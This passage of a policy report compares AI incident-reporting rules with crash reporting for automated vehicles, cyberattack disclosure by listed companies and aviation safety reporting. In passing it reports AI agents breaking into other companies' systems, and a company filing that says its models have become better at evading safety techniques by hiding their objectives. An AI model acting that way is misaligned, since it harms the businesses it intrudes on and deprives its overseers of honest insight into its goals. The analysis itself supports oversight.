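Whether the exclusion covers training and evaluation matters more than the dispute over the four harms, because most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during such work. If the exclusion applies, Article 55 would not require companies to report most of the incidents that have led people to call for reporting laws, however broadly the Commission reads "serious incident". Legislators could fix this by stating that the exclusion ends when a model acts on systems outside the developer's control.

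### Who else sees a report

The AI Office does not have to publish the reports it receives or share them with other developers. Article 55 makes the information in them, including trade secrets, confidential, though the AI Office can exchange it with national authorities under the act's confidentiality rules. Anyone may ask the Commission for a document under the EU's general transparency law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

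Some information circulates in summary form. According to Uuk, on 16 November the AI Office gave the act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, an overview of recent developments that covered incidents. Such an overview is useful for tracking general trends, but a developer checking whether its own test environment has the same fault would need technical details.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company told the AI Office everything. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the act's heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including safety test results. The act already lets the Commission evaluate models and appoint independent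 experts to do so, but testing a model is different from reconstructing what its agents did months earlier.

So far, other developers have learned more from OpenAI's public statements than from its report to the AI Office. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own logs. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, the act would not have required the Office to warn Anthropic.

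## Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

Companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, while the EU's duty to report serious AI incidents has applied only since August 2025. The US requirement comes from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued in June 2021. NHTSA used an existing power to demand information about possible vehicle defects, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

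### Who reports, and which crashes count

The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. They report on two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system.

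A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The table gives the current criteria from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
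|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle crashed alone or hit something | No report |

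The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, a term NHTSA defines broadly. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news article is enough, whether or not the company has verified it. The company must report the information it has and correct the report later. A carmaker therefore cannot wait until it has finished investigating, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. NHTSA also publishes the crash reports every month, with some redactions, while the states keep their AI incident reports confidential.

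### The 2025 amendment

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) cites a Reuters story that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended scrapping the order. NHTSA kept the order but loosened its requirements from 16 June 2025.

Companies previously had one day to report many of the serious crashes and had to update the report ten days after they received notice (Buchalter, *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies*, 2023). They now have five days and update a report only when they learn something new. NHTSA also added the $1,000 threshold for minor damage, stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed away, and usually accepts one report when several companies share responsibility for a vehicle. It estimates that the paperwork now takes the industry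 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

Most of these changes seem reasonable. NHTSA has found that reports of minor bumps seldom lead to further action. But companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to declare, which probably makes silence harder to interpret. Under the old rule, a company that hid a crash had to submit a false statement. Now it can file nothing, and an outsider cannot distinguish it from a company with no crashes. Dye's theory predicts that companies withhold more in such conditions, although here withholding is still illegal. Consumer Reports complained that the amendment did little about underreporting.

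NHTSA considered further changes in 2026 and rejected them. It declined to collect reports of near misses, or cases in which the automation avoided a crash, because this would increase the burden on industry. It also decided against independent verification of reports, arguing that this would slow reporting and that the agency can investigate where necessary. The present order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

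### How many reports there are, and what they lead to

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined NHTSA's files and found 2,450 distinct incidents involving automated driving systems between 2021 and 2026. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on such systems over the next three years, and 3,704 a year on Level 2 driver assistance. The Level 2 figure matches what the agency has been receiving, but the figure for automated driving systems is a forecast. It looks high compared with Jang's total for the whole period, even allowing for the rapid growth of robotaxi fleets.

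NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The worst crash caused one minor injury. By 20 August Avride had filed a recall of 223 vehicles because its software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. None of the state AI laws would require anyone to report a similar series of small failures by an AI agent.

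### What Cruise left out

By autumn 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had permission to carry paying passengers around San Francisco without a driver. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

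That night, Cruise told the press that its car had braked hard. By the next morning its leaders knew about the dragging, but the company kept giving journalists the earlier account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October.

| Authority | What Cruise told it at first | What the authority did |
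|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Played video of the crash at a meeting on 3 October, without mentioning the dragging | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| NHTSA | Did not mention the dragging in a video meeting, its one-day report or its ten-day update | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer reporting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Left the dragging out of a phone call on 3 October and sent the full video on 19 October | Suspended its driverless passenger permit and later accepted a $112,500 settlement |

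The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise says it played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to show everything, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials in several meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

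The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended the permits, on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were not safe for the public.

Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

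The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company of Cruise's size. The permit suspensions cost it far more, because they stopped it from operating in its main market. It is hard to say how much of this loss resulted from the omission. A candid report would still have described a car dragging an injured woman along a street, and the DMV might have suspended the permits on safety grounds alone. General Motors gave the cost of expansion and growing competition as its reasons for leaving the business.

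Even so, leaving out the dragging was a bad bet. The chance of discovery (q in the worked example) was close to 1, because a complete video existed, officials could demand it, and more than 100 employees knew what was on it.

The Cruise case offers mixed support for mandatory reporting. Cruise met the one-day deadline, and its report contained no obvious gap. Officials at different agencies discovered the omission because they talked to one another and could ask for the recording. An office that received only a "short and plain statement" under SB 53 might never have noticed it. California also issues no operating permit to frontier developers, so it has no permit to suspend if one of them files a misleading report.

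### Tesla's late reports

Cruise filed on time but left out the most important fact. NHTSA suspects Tesla of reporting crashes months after they happened, and opened an inquiry on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). NHTSA noted in its opening summary that Tesla had filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the timing to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

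NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, lists 123 suspect reports. Many have consecutive reference numbers, which fits the account of batch filing. If NHTSA could treat each report as a separate violation, and all were equally late, the penalties would reach the $139 million ceiling once the reports were about 41 days late. But the agency would first have to show when Tesla had notice of each crash. If a data fault really kept the company from learning about the crashes, the reporting period may not have started.

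NHTSA also suspected that Tesla had not reported some crashes at all. In its September letter, NHTSA wrote that it had received information about customers' claims involving crashes that Tesla might not have reported, and asked for a list of every such case. On 10 October, NHTSA replaced this letter with a new one, in which it asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data does not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a particular crash described in a newspaper, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data.

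Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, including how the company identifies and investigates crashes. Tesla's reasons included the risk that "nefarious actors" would use the information to smear the brand. Outsiders therefore cannot check Tesla's explanation. The inquiry appears to still be open, and NHTSA has not announced a finding or a penalty.

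A separate investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas has since given the agency more reason for concern. The agency is examining whether FSD detects when glare, dust or similar conditions are blinding its cameras. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving the system. The agency believes this could have caused underreporting, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, killed a person. Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the part of the software under investigation.

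The order defines notice broadly, so a company cannot easily ignore what it has been told. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that a company must pass on new information but need not take extra steps to gather it. A carmaker with poor crash detection can therefore file few reports without breaking the rule.

### What the public data can and cannot show

The published files cannot show which companies are safer, though people often use them to rank companies. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. They also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Some manufacturers receive detailed data from their cars within moments of a crash, while others may learn of it only if the owner complains.

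Suppose two companies operate the same kind of vehicle on similar roads. The numbers are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 20 million | 5 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 80 | 50 |
| Share the company learns about | 100% | 60% |
| Reports filed | 80 | 30 |
| Reports per million miles | 4 | 6 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 4 | 10 |

The public sees only the row of reports filed, in which A looks almost three times as dangerous as B. Mileage reverses the order, but it still understates the difference, because:

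reports per mile = share of crashes detected × actual crashes per mile

If B learned about only 20% of its crashes, it would file 10 reports, or 2 per million miles. B would then look twice as safe as A, even to someone who knew the mileage, although its actual crash rate is two and a half times as high. If B later installed better telemetry and detected every crash, its reports would rise from 10 to 50 with no change in safety. A company that expects headlines about that increase has some reason to delay the upgrade.

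Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its mileage, so its figures show the first of these effects. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts Waymo's reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates the miles driven in each city. San Francisco had 254 crashes and Austin only 74, but Austin's rate was higher, at about 10.2 per million miles compared with 7.0. Austin's rate is probably too high, however, because the estimate divides recent miles according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo has ever driven, and Waymo started in Austin later.

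Comparisons over time have similar problems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving automated driving systems fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven rose about 3.3 times. Total incidents therefore nearly doubled. Some of the fall in the rate may be artificial, since NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in mid-2025.

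Redactions limit what readers can learn from an individual report. A company may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written account of the crash. These are often the details an outsider most needs to judge whether the automation was at fault. NHTSA hides the information once a company files a proper claim, before deciding whether the claim is justified. One crash can also appear in several reports, because companies file updates and two companies may hold different information about it. NHTSA adds a shared identifier to help readers match these reports, but warns that it can be missing or wrong.

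NHTSA has declined to add mileage to the order. It describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a scorecard, and says it can request mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing risk. NHTSA's reasoning is a fair defence of the order's original purpose, but total mileage would make the data much more useful to the public. Reporting it would add one number per company, which seems a small burden compared with thousands of crash reports. Developers of chatbots and AI agents seldom publish comparable usage figures.

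Researchers can answer some questions without mileage data. Jang compared the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have, and checked which vehicle hit the other in the more serious rear-end collisions. For every 100 in which another vehicle hit an automated one from behind, there were about 12 in which the automated vehicle hit the one ahead. For human drivers the two numbers are equal by definition. A robotaxi driving empty to its next passenger has nobody inside to injure, and Jang found that differences in how many people were in the vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

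## What listed companies disclose about cyberattacks

Nobody knows how many crashes carmakers leave out of their reports to NHTSA. Researchers have come closer to measuring unreported cyberattacks on companies listed on American stock exchanges. Customers, security firms and hackers have revealed some of the attacks companies kept quiet about. Researchers can compare these with the attacks companies announced, using the fall in the share price as a rough measure of the damage.

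### Attacks that companies hid

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne made this comparison and summarised it in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They studied 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before an outsider discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases an outsider revealed an attack that the company had known about for at least two days but had not disclosed. The retailer Target, for example, confirmed a theft of data on about 40 million payment cards only after customers and card companies had exposed it. In the other 86 cases an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors.

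When companies disclosed an attack themselves, their shares fell relative to the market by an average of 0.33% within three days and 0.72% within a month. When an outsider revealed an attack that the company had withheld, the average falls over the same periods were 1.47% and 3.56%. The researchers concluded that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones.

They also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. In Dye's model, investors mark down a silent company's shares by s × H, where s is the probability that it is hiding an attack and H is the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager discloses an attack if admitting it would cost less than this markdown. At the largest loss that a manager would still disclose, T, the two are equal:

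T = s × H

The 3.56% fall is the estimate of H. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and T, their average, 0.72%, is half of T, so T is 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives an s of about 40%. On this estimate, managers stay silent about serious attacks until investors think there is about a 40% chance they are hiding one.

The 40% figure depends heavily on the assumptions and data used. It could be as low as 20% without the assumption that losses are evenly spread, and it rises to 69% if companies' own damage estimates replace the share prices.

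The study also cannot prove that companies stayed silent because an attack was severe. Its sample leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, so if outsiders are more likely to discover severe attacks, the withheld cases in the sample will look worse than withheld attacks in general. The fall in the share price also combines the damage from the attack with investors' distrust of a company that hid it. The researchers tried to separate the two using the 38 cases in which the company had published a damage estimate. Withholding was associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 percentage points, but the evidence for this is statistically weak. The distinction matters less to a company deciding whether to report, since damage and distrust both count towards L, its total loss if the attack comes out.

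Analyst coverage also fits the idea that companies disclose when they expect to be found out. An average of 14 stock analysts followed the companies that disclosed, compared with 10 for those that withheld. Amir, Levi and Livne think fear of litigation is probably the real reason for most silence, because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. But technology companies, which they treat as especially exposed to lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. Companies can be sued for disclosing an attack or for concealing it, so the overall effect of litigation isn't obvious. Technology companies may also disclose more because they detect and repair attacks faster.

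Legal duties to report seem to make companies slightly more likely to disclose attacks. Companies incorporated in states with strict reporting laws withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. But the 12% represents only six attacks, and the state of incorporation is a rough guide to a company's duties, since breach laws often depend on where its customers live.

A later study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) suggests a more personal motive for silence. They found significant share trading by managers who knew about attacks their companies had withheld. Managers traded less on such information when state law clearly required the company to report than when disclosure was left to their discretion.

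Disclosure may also do less harm than managers fear. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fell when companies disclosed their first hack, but the market's reaction was short-lived. The effects on companies' own policies lasted up to five years.

### The four-day rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a stricter disclosure rule in July 2023. It took effect that December, according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*. A listed company must file a public notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The notice describes the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company. The US Attorney General can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

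An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so a company that wants more time can take longer to decide. The SEC tried to limit this by requiring companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but companies can dispute what counts as unreasonable.

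At first, some companies disclosed more than the rule required, filing notices about incidents that they described as immaterial or had not finished assessing. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company filings, asked companies to report such incidents under a different heading so that investors could tell which ones mattered. The early filings suggest that some companies prefer to disclose quickly and stress that the damage is small. But the filings cannot be used to count the companies that filed nothing because they wrongly judged an incident immaterial.

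The SEC has punished misleading disclosures under its older rules. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay about $7 million in total over how they described intrusions linked to the 2020 hack of the software company SolarWinds. Unisys agreed to pay the largest penalty, $4 million. It had described the risk of such attacks as hypothetical even though it knew hackers had already broken in.

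LexBlog reports that five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the four-day rule. They object, among other things, that public notices conflict with other rules under which companies report attacks confidentially. Criminals can also exploit the rule. In November 2023, just before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack on it. The SEC's page for the *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists no decision, and the rule appears to remain in force as adopted.

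### Uber's concealed breach

In November 2016 hackers told Uber, the ride-hailing company, that they had stolen its data. They had taken the personal details of 57 million customers and information on 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, was already investigating Uber's data security because of an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC roughly ten days before the hackers made contact.

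Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who find security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive, and dismissed Sullivan.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. He also argued that if the crime consisted of withholding information, prosecutors had to prove he had a duty to disclose it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025).

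The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously rejected Sullivan's appeal in March 2025. Swift (2025) reported in *Former Uber security chief Sullivan's conviction affirmed by US appeals court* that the court stressed "the importance of transparency even in failure situations", especially during a federal investigation. Sullivan's lawyer told Courthouse News that the decision would unfairly put people on the "cybersecurity front lines" at risk. In November, the court declined to rehear the case. Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court, which scheduled discussion of the petition for 25 June 2026, according to the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

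Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement with the Justice Department in 2022, partly because its new management had disclosed the breach. It had already paid $148 million to settle with the states. Sullivan's personal risk was very different from the company's. A manager at risk of a criminal record may insist on disclosure even when silence would save the company money. The same risk may also lead security staff to avoid written records or decline senior jobs.

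The case sets a narrow precedent for AI companies. Sullivan's obstruction charge depended on an existing federal investigation, so an employee who hid an AI incident before any agency was asking questions would probably not commit the same crime. Misprision requires an underlying felony, and there may be none if an AI agent broke into a company without any person intending it. The risk is much more serious once a federal investigation begins, as Cruise found after filing its false report.

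### What Anthropic must tell its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. On 18 November it reportedly priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (2026) reported that trading would start on the Nasdaq the next day.

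The public filing for a share sale must describe the material risks of buying the shares, and investors can sue if it misstates or omits a material fact the law requires. No rule requires a list of AI incidents. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June, then published its accounts of Claude's break-ins, the false police tip and the visa applications before the public filing. A company about to sell shares has an extra reason to disclose incidents that might later look material, though no published evidence shows that this influenced Anthropic.

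Anthropic described the risks of its technology at great length. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the company played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

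Warnings about possible incidents are a poor substitute for reports of actual ones. The Unisys penalty suggests that a company takes a legal risk if it describes an event as a possibility when it knows the event has already occurred. But the Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure, that a company's silence violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something else the company has told investors misleading. A company that talks often about safety therefore has more statements to keep accurate, and perhaps a reason to make fewer of them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic listed among its risks that opponents in court could cite its past comments on the dangers of AI.

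Now that Anthropic is listed, the four-day rule also applies to it. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the data in them. This definition fits an attack on an AI company much better than an attack by its models. The table shows how the definition applies to four kinds of event.

| Event at a listed AI developer | Does the four-day rule cover it? |
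|---|---|
| Hackers steal the weights of its main model | Yes, if the theft is material |
| Its own agents take control of one of its servers | Probably, if this is material |
| Its agents break into another company | Probably not, unless its own systems or data are also in danger; the victim may have to report if it is listed |
| A model deceives the developer during a test, without doing damage | Probably not |

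Google's behaviour in 2026 supports this reading. Its parent company has been listed for more than twenty years, but Google did not tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies until the Wall Street Journal asked.

### Why an incident can be dangerous but not material

Materiality depends on what matters to a particular company's investors, so a large company can treat a serious incident as minor. Suppose an agent causes $100 million of damage to other businesses and its developer has to pay for all of it. That would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. A developer with annual revenue of $100 million might not survive paying for the same damage, and its investors would certainly want to know about it.

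Near misses are even less likely to qualify as material. If an agent almost disables a hospital's computers and then stops, investors lose nothing unless the public finds out. In principle, managers should ask how investors would react if they knew. The SEC has told companies to consider damage to their reputation and customer relationships as well as financial losses. But managers make this judgement in private, and those who expect the incident to stay secret can easily persuade themselves that it is immaterial.

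Investors may still press for more information than the law requires. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats the danger from autonomous agents as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. The analyst advises investors to look for disclosures of material AI safety incidents.

Being listed also makes it riskier for a company to hide a material incident. If Anthropic's shares fell by the one-month averages that Amir, Levi and Livne found, an incident it disclosed would cost shareholders about $11 billion, and one it hid that later came out would cost them about $53 billion. These figures are only illustrative, since the averages come from cyberattacks on much smaller companies, but even a small fraction of the difference would far exceed California's maximum fine of $1 million. Stock analysts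 will also follow the company closely, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. These risks do little to encourage companies to report immaterial incidents.

Chakravorti objects that the filing treats harm to the public mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else, based partly on a register of AI risks he created. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a public purpose. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically to shareholders on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. These reports could be a natural place to disclose incidents, but the law does not require them to cover incidents or to be made public.

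### A mutual insurer for AI companies

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to report incidents that neither the SEC nor the states require them to disclose. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. The three argue that lawsuits are too slow to manage AI risk, and that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest in the subject, because they founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which provides insurance and safety certification for AI agents.

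A mutual insurer could give a company some of the benefit that its report brings to others. In the worked example, reporting cost the company 10, silence cost it 3 on average, and the 50 that a report would save went entirely to others. Suppose the 50 consists of insured losses at four other developers, and all five companies share losses equally through a mutual. Silence then costs the company an average of 13, the original 3 plus its 10 share of those losses, so reporting becomes cheaper. The mutual could strengthen this incentive by refusing to pay for incidents that a member had hidden. Insurers already commonly require prompt notice of anything that may lead to a claim.

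The example favors the proposal because it assumes that the mutual bears all the losses. Harm to people who never sue, or who cannot prove what caused it, would cost the members nothing. The members would also all want to keep an incident quiet if publicity would bring more claims. Unless the mutual also had to report to a regulator, they might learn a great deal from one another's failures without the public learning much.

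Competitors may not want to show each other details of their models and safeguards, and a group of rivals that sets common standards could face antitrust complaints. Careless developers might refuse to join unless a law or their customers required it. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and could pay for most incidents itself.

A mutual with few members would also struggle to cover a catastrophe, particularly if several of them used similar methods and had the same fault. Anthropic warned in its filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The mutual could cap its payouts, but its members would then have less money at stake in preventing the worst failures. A mutual seems better suited to smaller, more frequent incidents such as the break-ins of 2026, which are also the ones securities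 law is least likely to make companies disclose.

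## Aviation's protected reports

In June 2026, pilots, cabin crew, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States filed almost 12,000 reports of safety problems, many about their own mistakes. The reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can fine pilots or suspend their licences. The designers of SAFE, a proposed exchange for reports of AI incidents, cite ASRS as a model. But ASRS mainly protects individuals. The FAA's separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations is closer to what an AI company would need, but it has a worse record.

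### Why pilots distrusted the regulator's own scheme

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

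The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly, but it received few reports. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* (Reynard) explains that people hesitate to describe their errors to an authority that can punish them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) adds that pilots and others who had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near collisions believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme.

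The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to take over. The FAA has since acknowledged that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA began collecting reports in April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the project.

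The FAA had offered a similar waiver before NASA took over, so leniency alone evidently wasn't enough. Having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA probably made most of the difference. The main aviation organisations had also agreed to recommend the system to their members after winning some changes to how it handled names.

### From a report to an alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how NASA handles a report:

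1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA sends any report of a crime to the Justice Department, and any report of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The FAA receives both kinds, with the names still attached.
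3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved, date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It later destroys the original report.
5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to an organisation that can fix it. Selected reports also go into a public database and a monthly newsletter.

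NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In a 2023 case, it passed on a report about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots had trouble seeing in bad weather.

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) lists 11,992 reports and 35 alerts for June. Since 1976 there has been about one alert for every 280 reports. The other reports are still useful because several that look trivial on their own can together reveal a pattern. But NASA does not verify reports and nobody has to file one, so the totals cannot show how often a mistake occurs or whether flying is getting safer. Some reports are also copies that airlines forward from their internal reporting systems.

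Nearly all of the June reports came from individual workers or private pilots. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 5,792, flight attendants filed 2,022, and pilots in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, filed 1,896.

### What a pilot gains by reporting

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar records. If it does, the pilot can produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

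- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA may still record a violation. The waiver is also only agency policy, although TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* calls it statutory.

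This protects a pilot much better than an ordinary safe harbour protects a company. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 in pay, and the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering the violation. Staying silent then costs the pilot $1,000 on average. Filing a report leaves the chance of discovery at 5%, because the FAA never learns who filed, and it removes the suspension if the FAA finds out anyway. Apart from the time it takes, a pilot who meets the conditions is therefore better off filing, however small the chance of discovery. The company in the worked example, by contrast, had to give up its secrecy to report, so it was certain to lose D.

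The last condition also gives pilots less reason to avoid looking for violations, since the ten days can start when a pilot *should* have noticed the violation. The version of the policy that Reynard quotes counted the ten days only from the violation.

The waiver originally protected everybody involved in an incident if one of them reported it. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this protection because he thought it prevented proper enforcement, but pilots' groups objected and the FAA settled for a narrower waiver. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought that such a system might succeed without any waiver, but not without the promise that reports would never be used against the people who filed them. Reports have since grown from about 400 a month to more than 10,000, so narrowing the waiver evidently did not ruin the system, though online filing and the copies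 from airlines account for some of that growth.

### Airlines that disclose their own violations

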